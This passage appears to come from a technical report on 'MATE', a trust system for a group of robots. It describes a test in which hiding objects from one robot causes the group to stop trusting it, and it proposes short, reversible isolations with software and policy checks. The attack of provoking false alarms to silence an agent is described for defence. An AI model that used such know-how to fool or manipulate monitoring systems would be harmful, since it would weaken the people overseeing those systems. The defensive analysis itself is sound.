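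MATE's third test suggests that a little interference might be enough to silence an agent. Hiding two objects from one agent hardly affected the shared picture, but trust in that agent fell quickly. An attacker with that aim would have succeeded, and if the agent had been the only one with a view of some corner, the rest of the group would have lost that view.

Raising the threshold would reduce this risk but let more real takeovers through. A better response is to make each isolation short and easy to reverse. The observer can stop the robot at the kerb, feed known readings to its policy, compare its software with the approved version and release it if the results are normal. Repeated alarms followed by normal results suggest a recurring fault or someone provoking the alarms, so the observer should check what is happening around the robot when the alarms occur before withdrawing it again.
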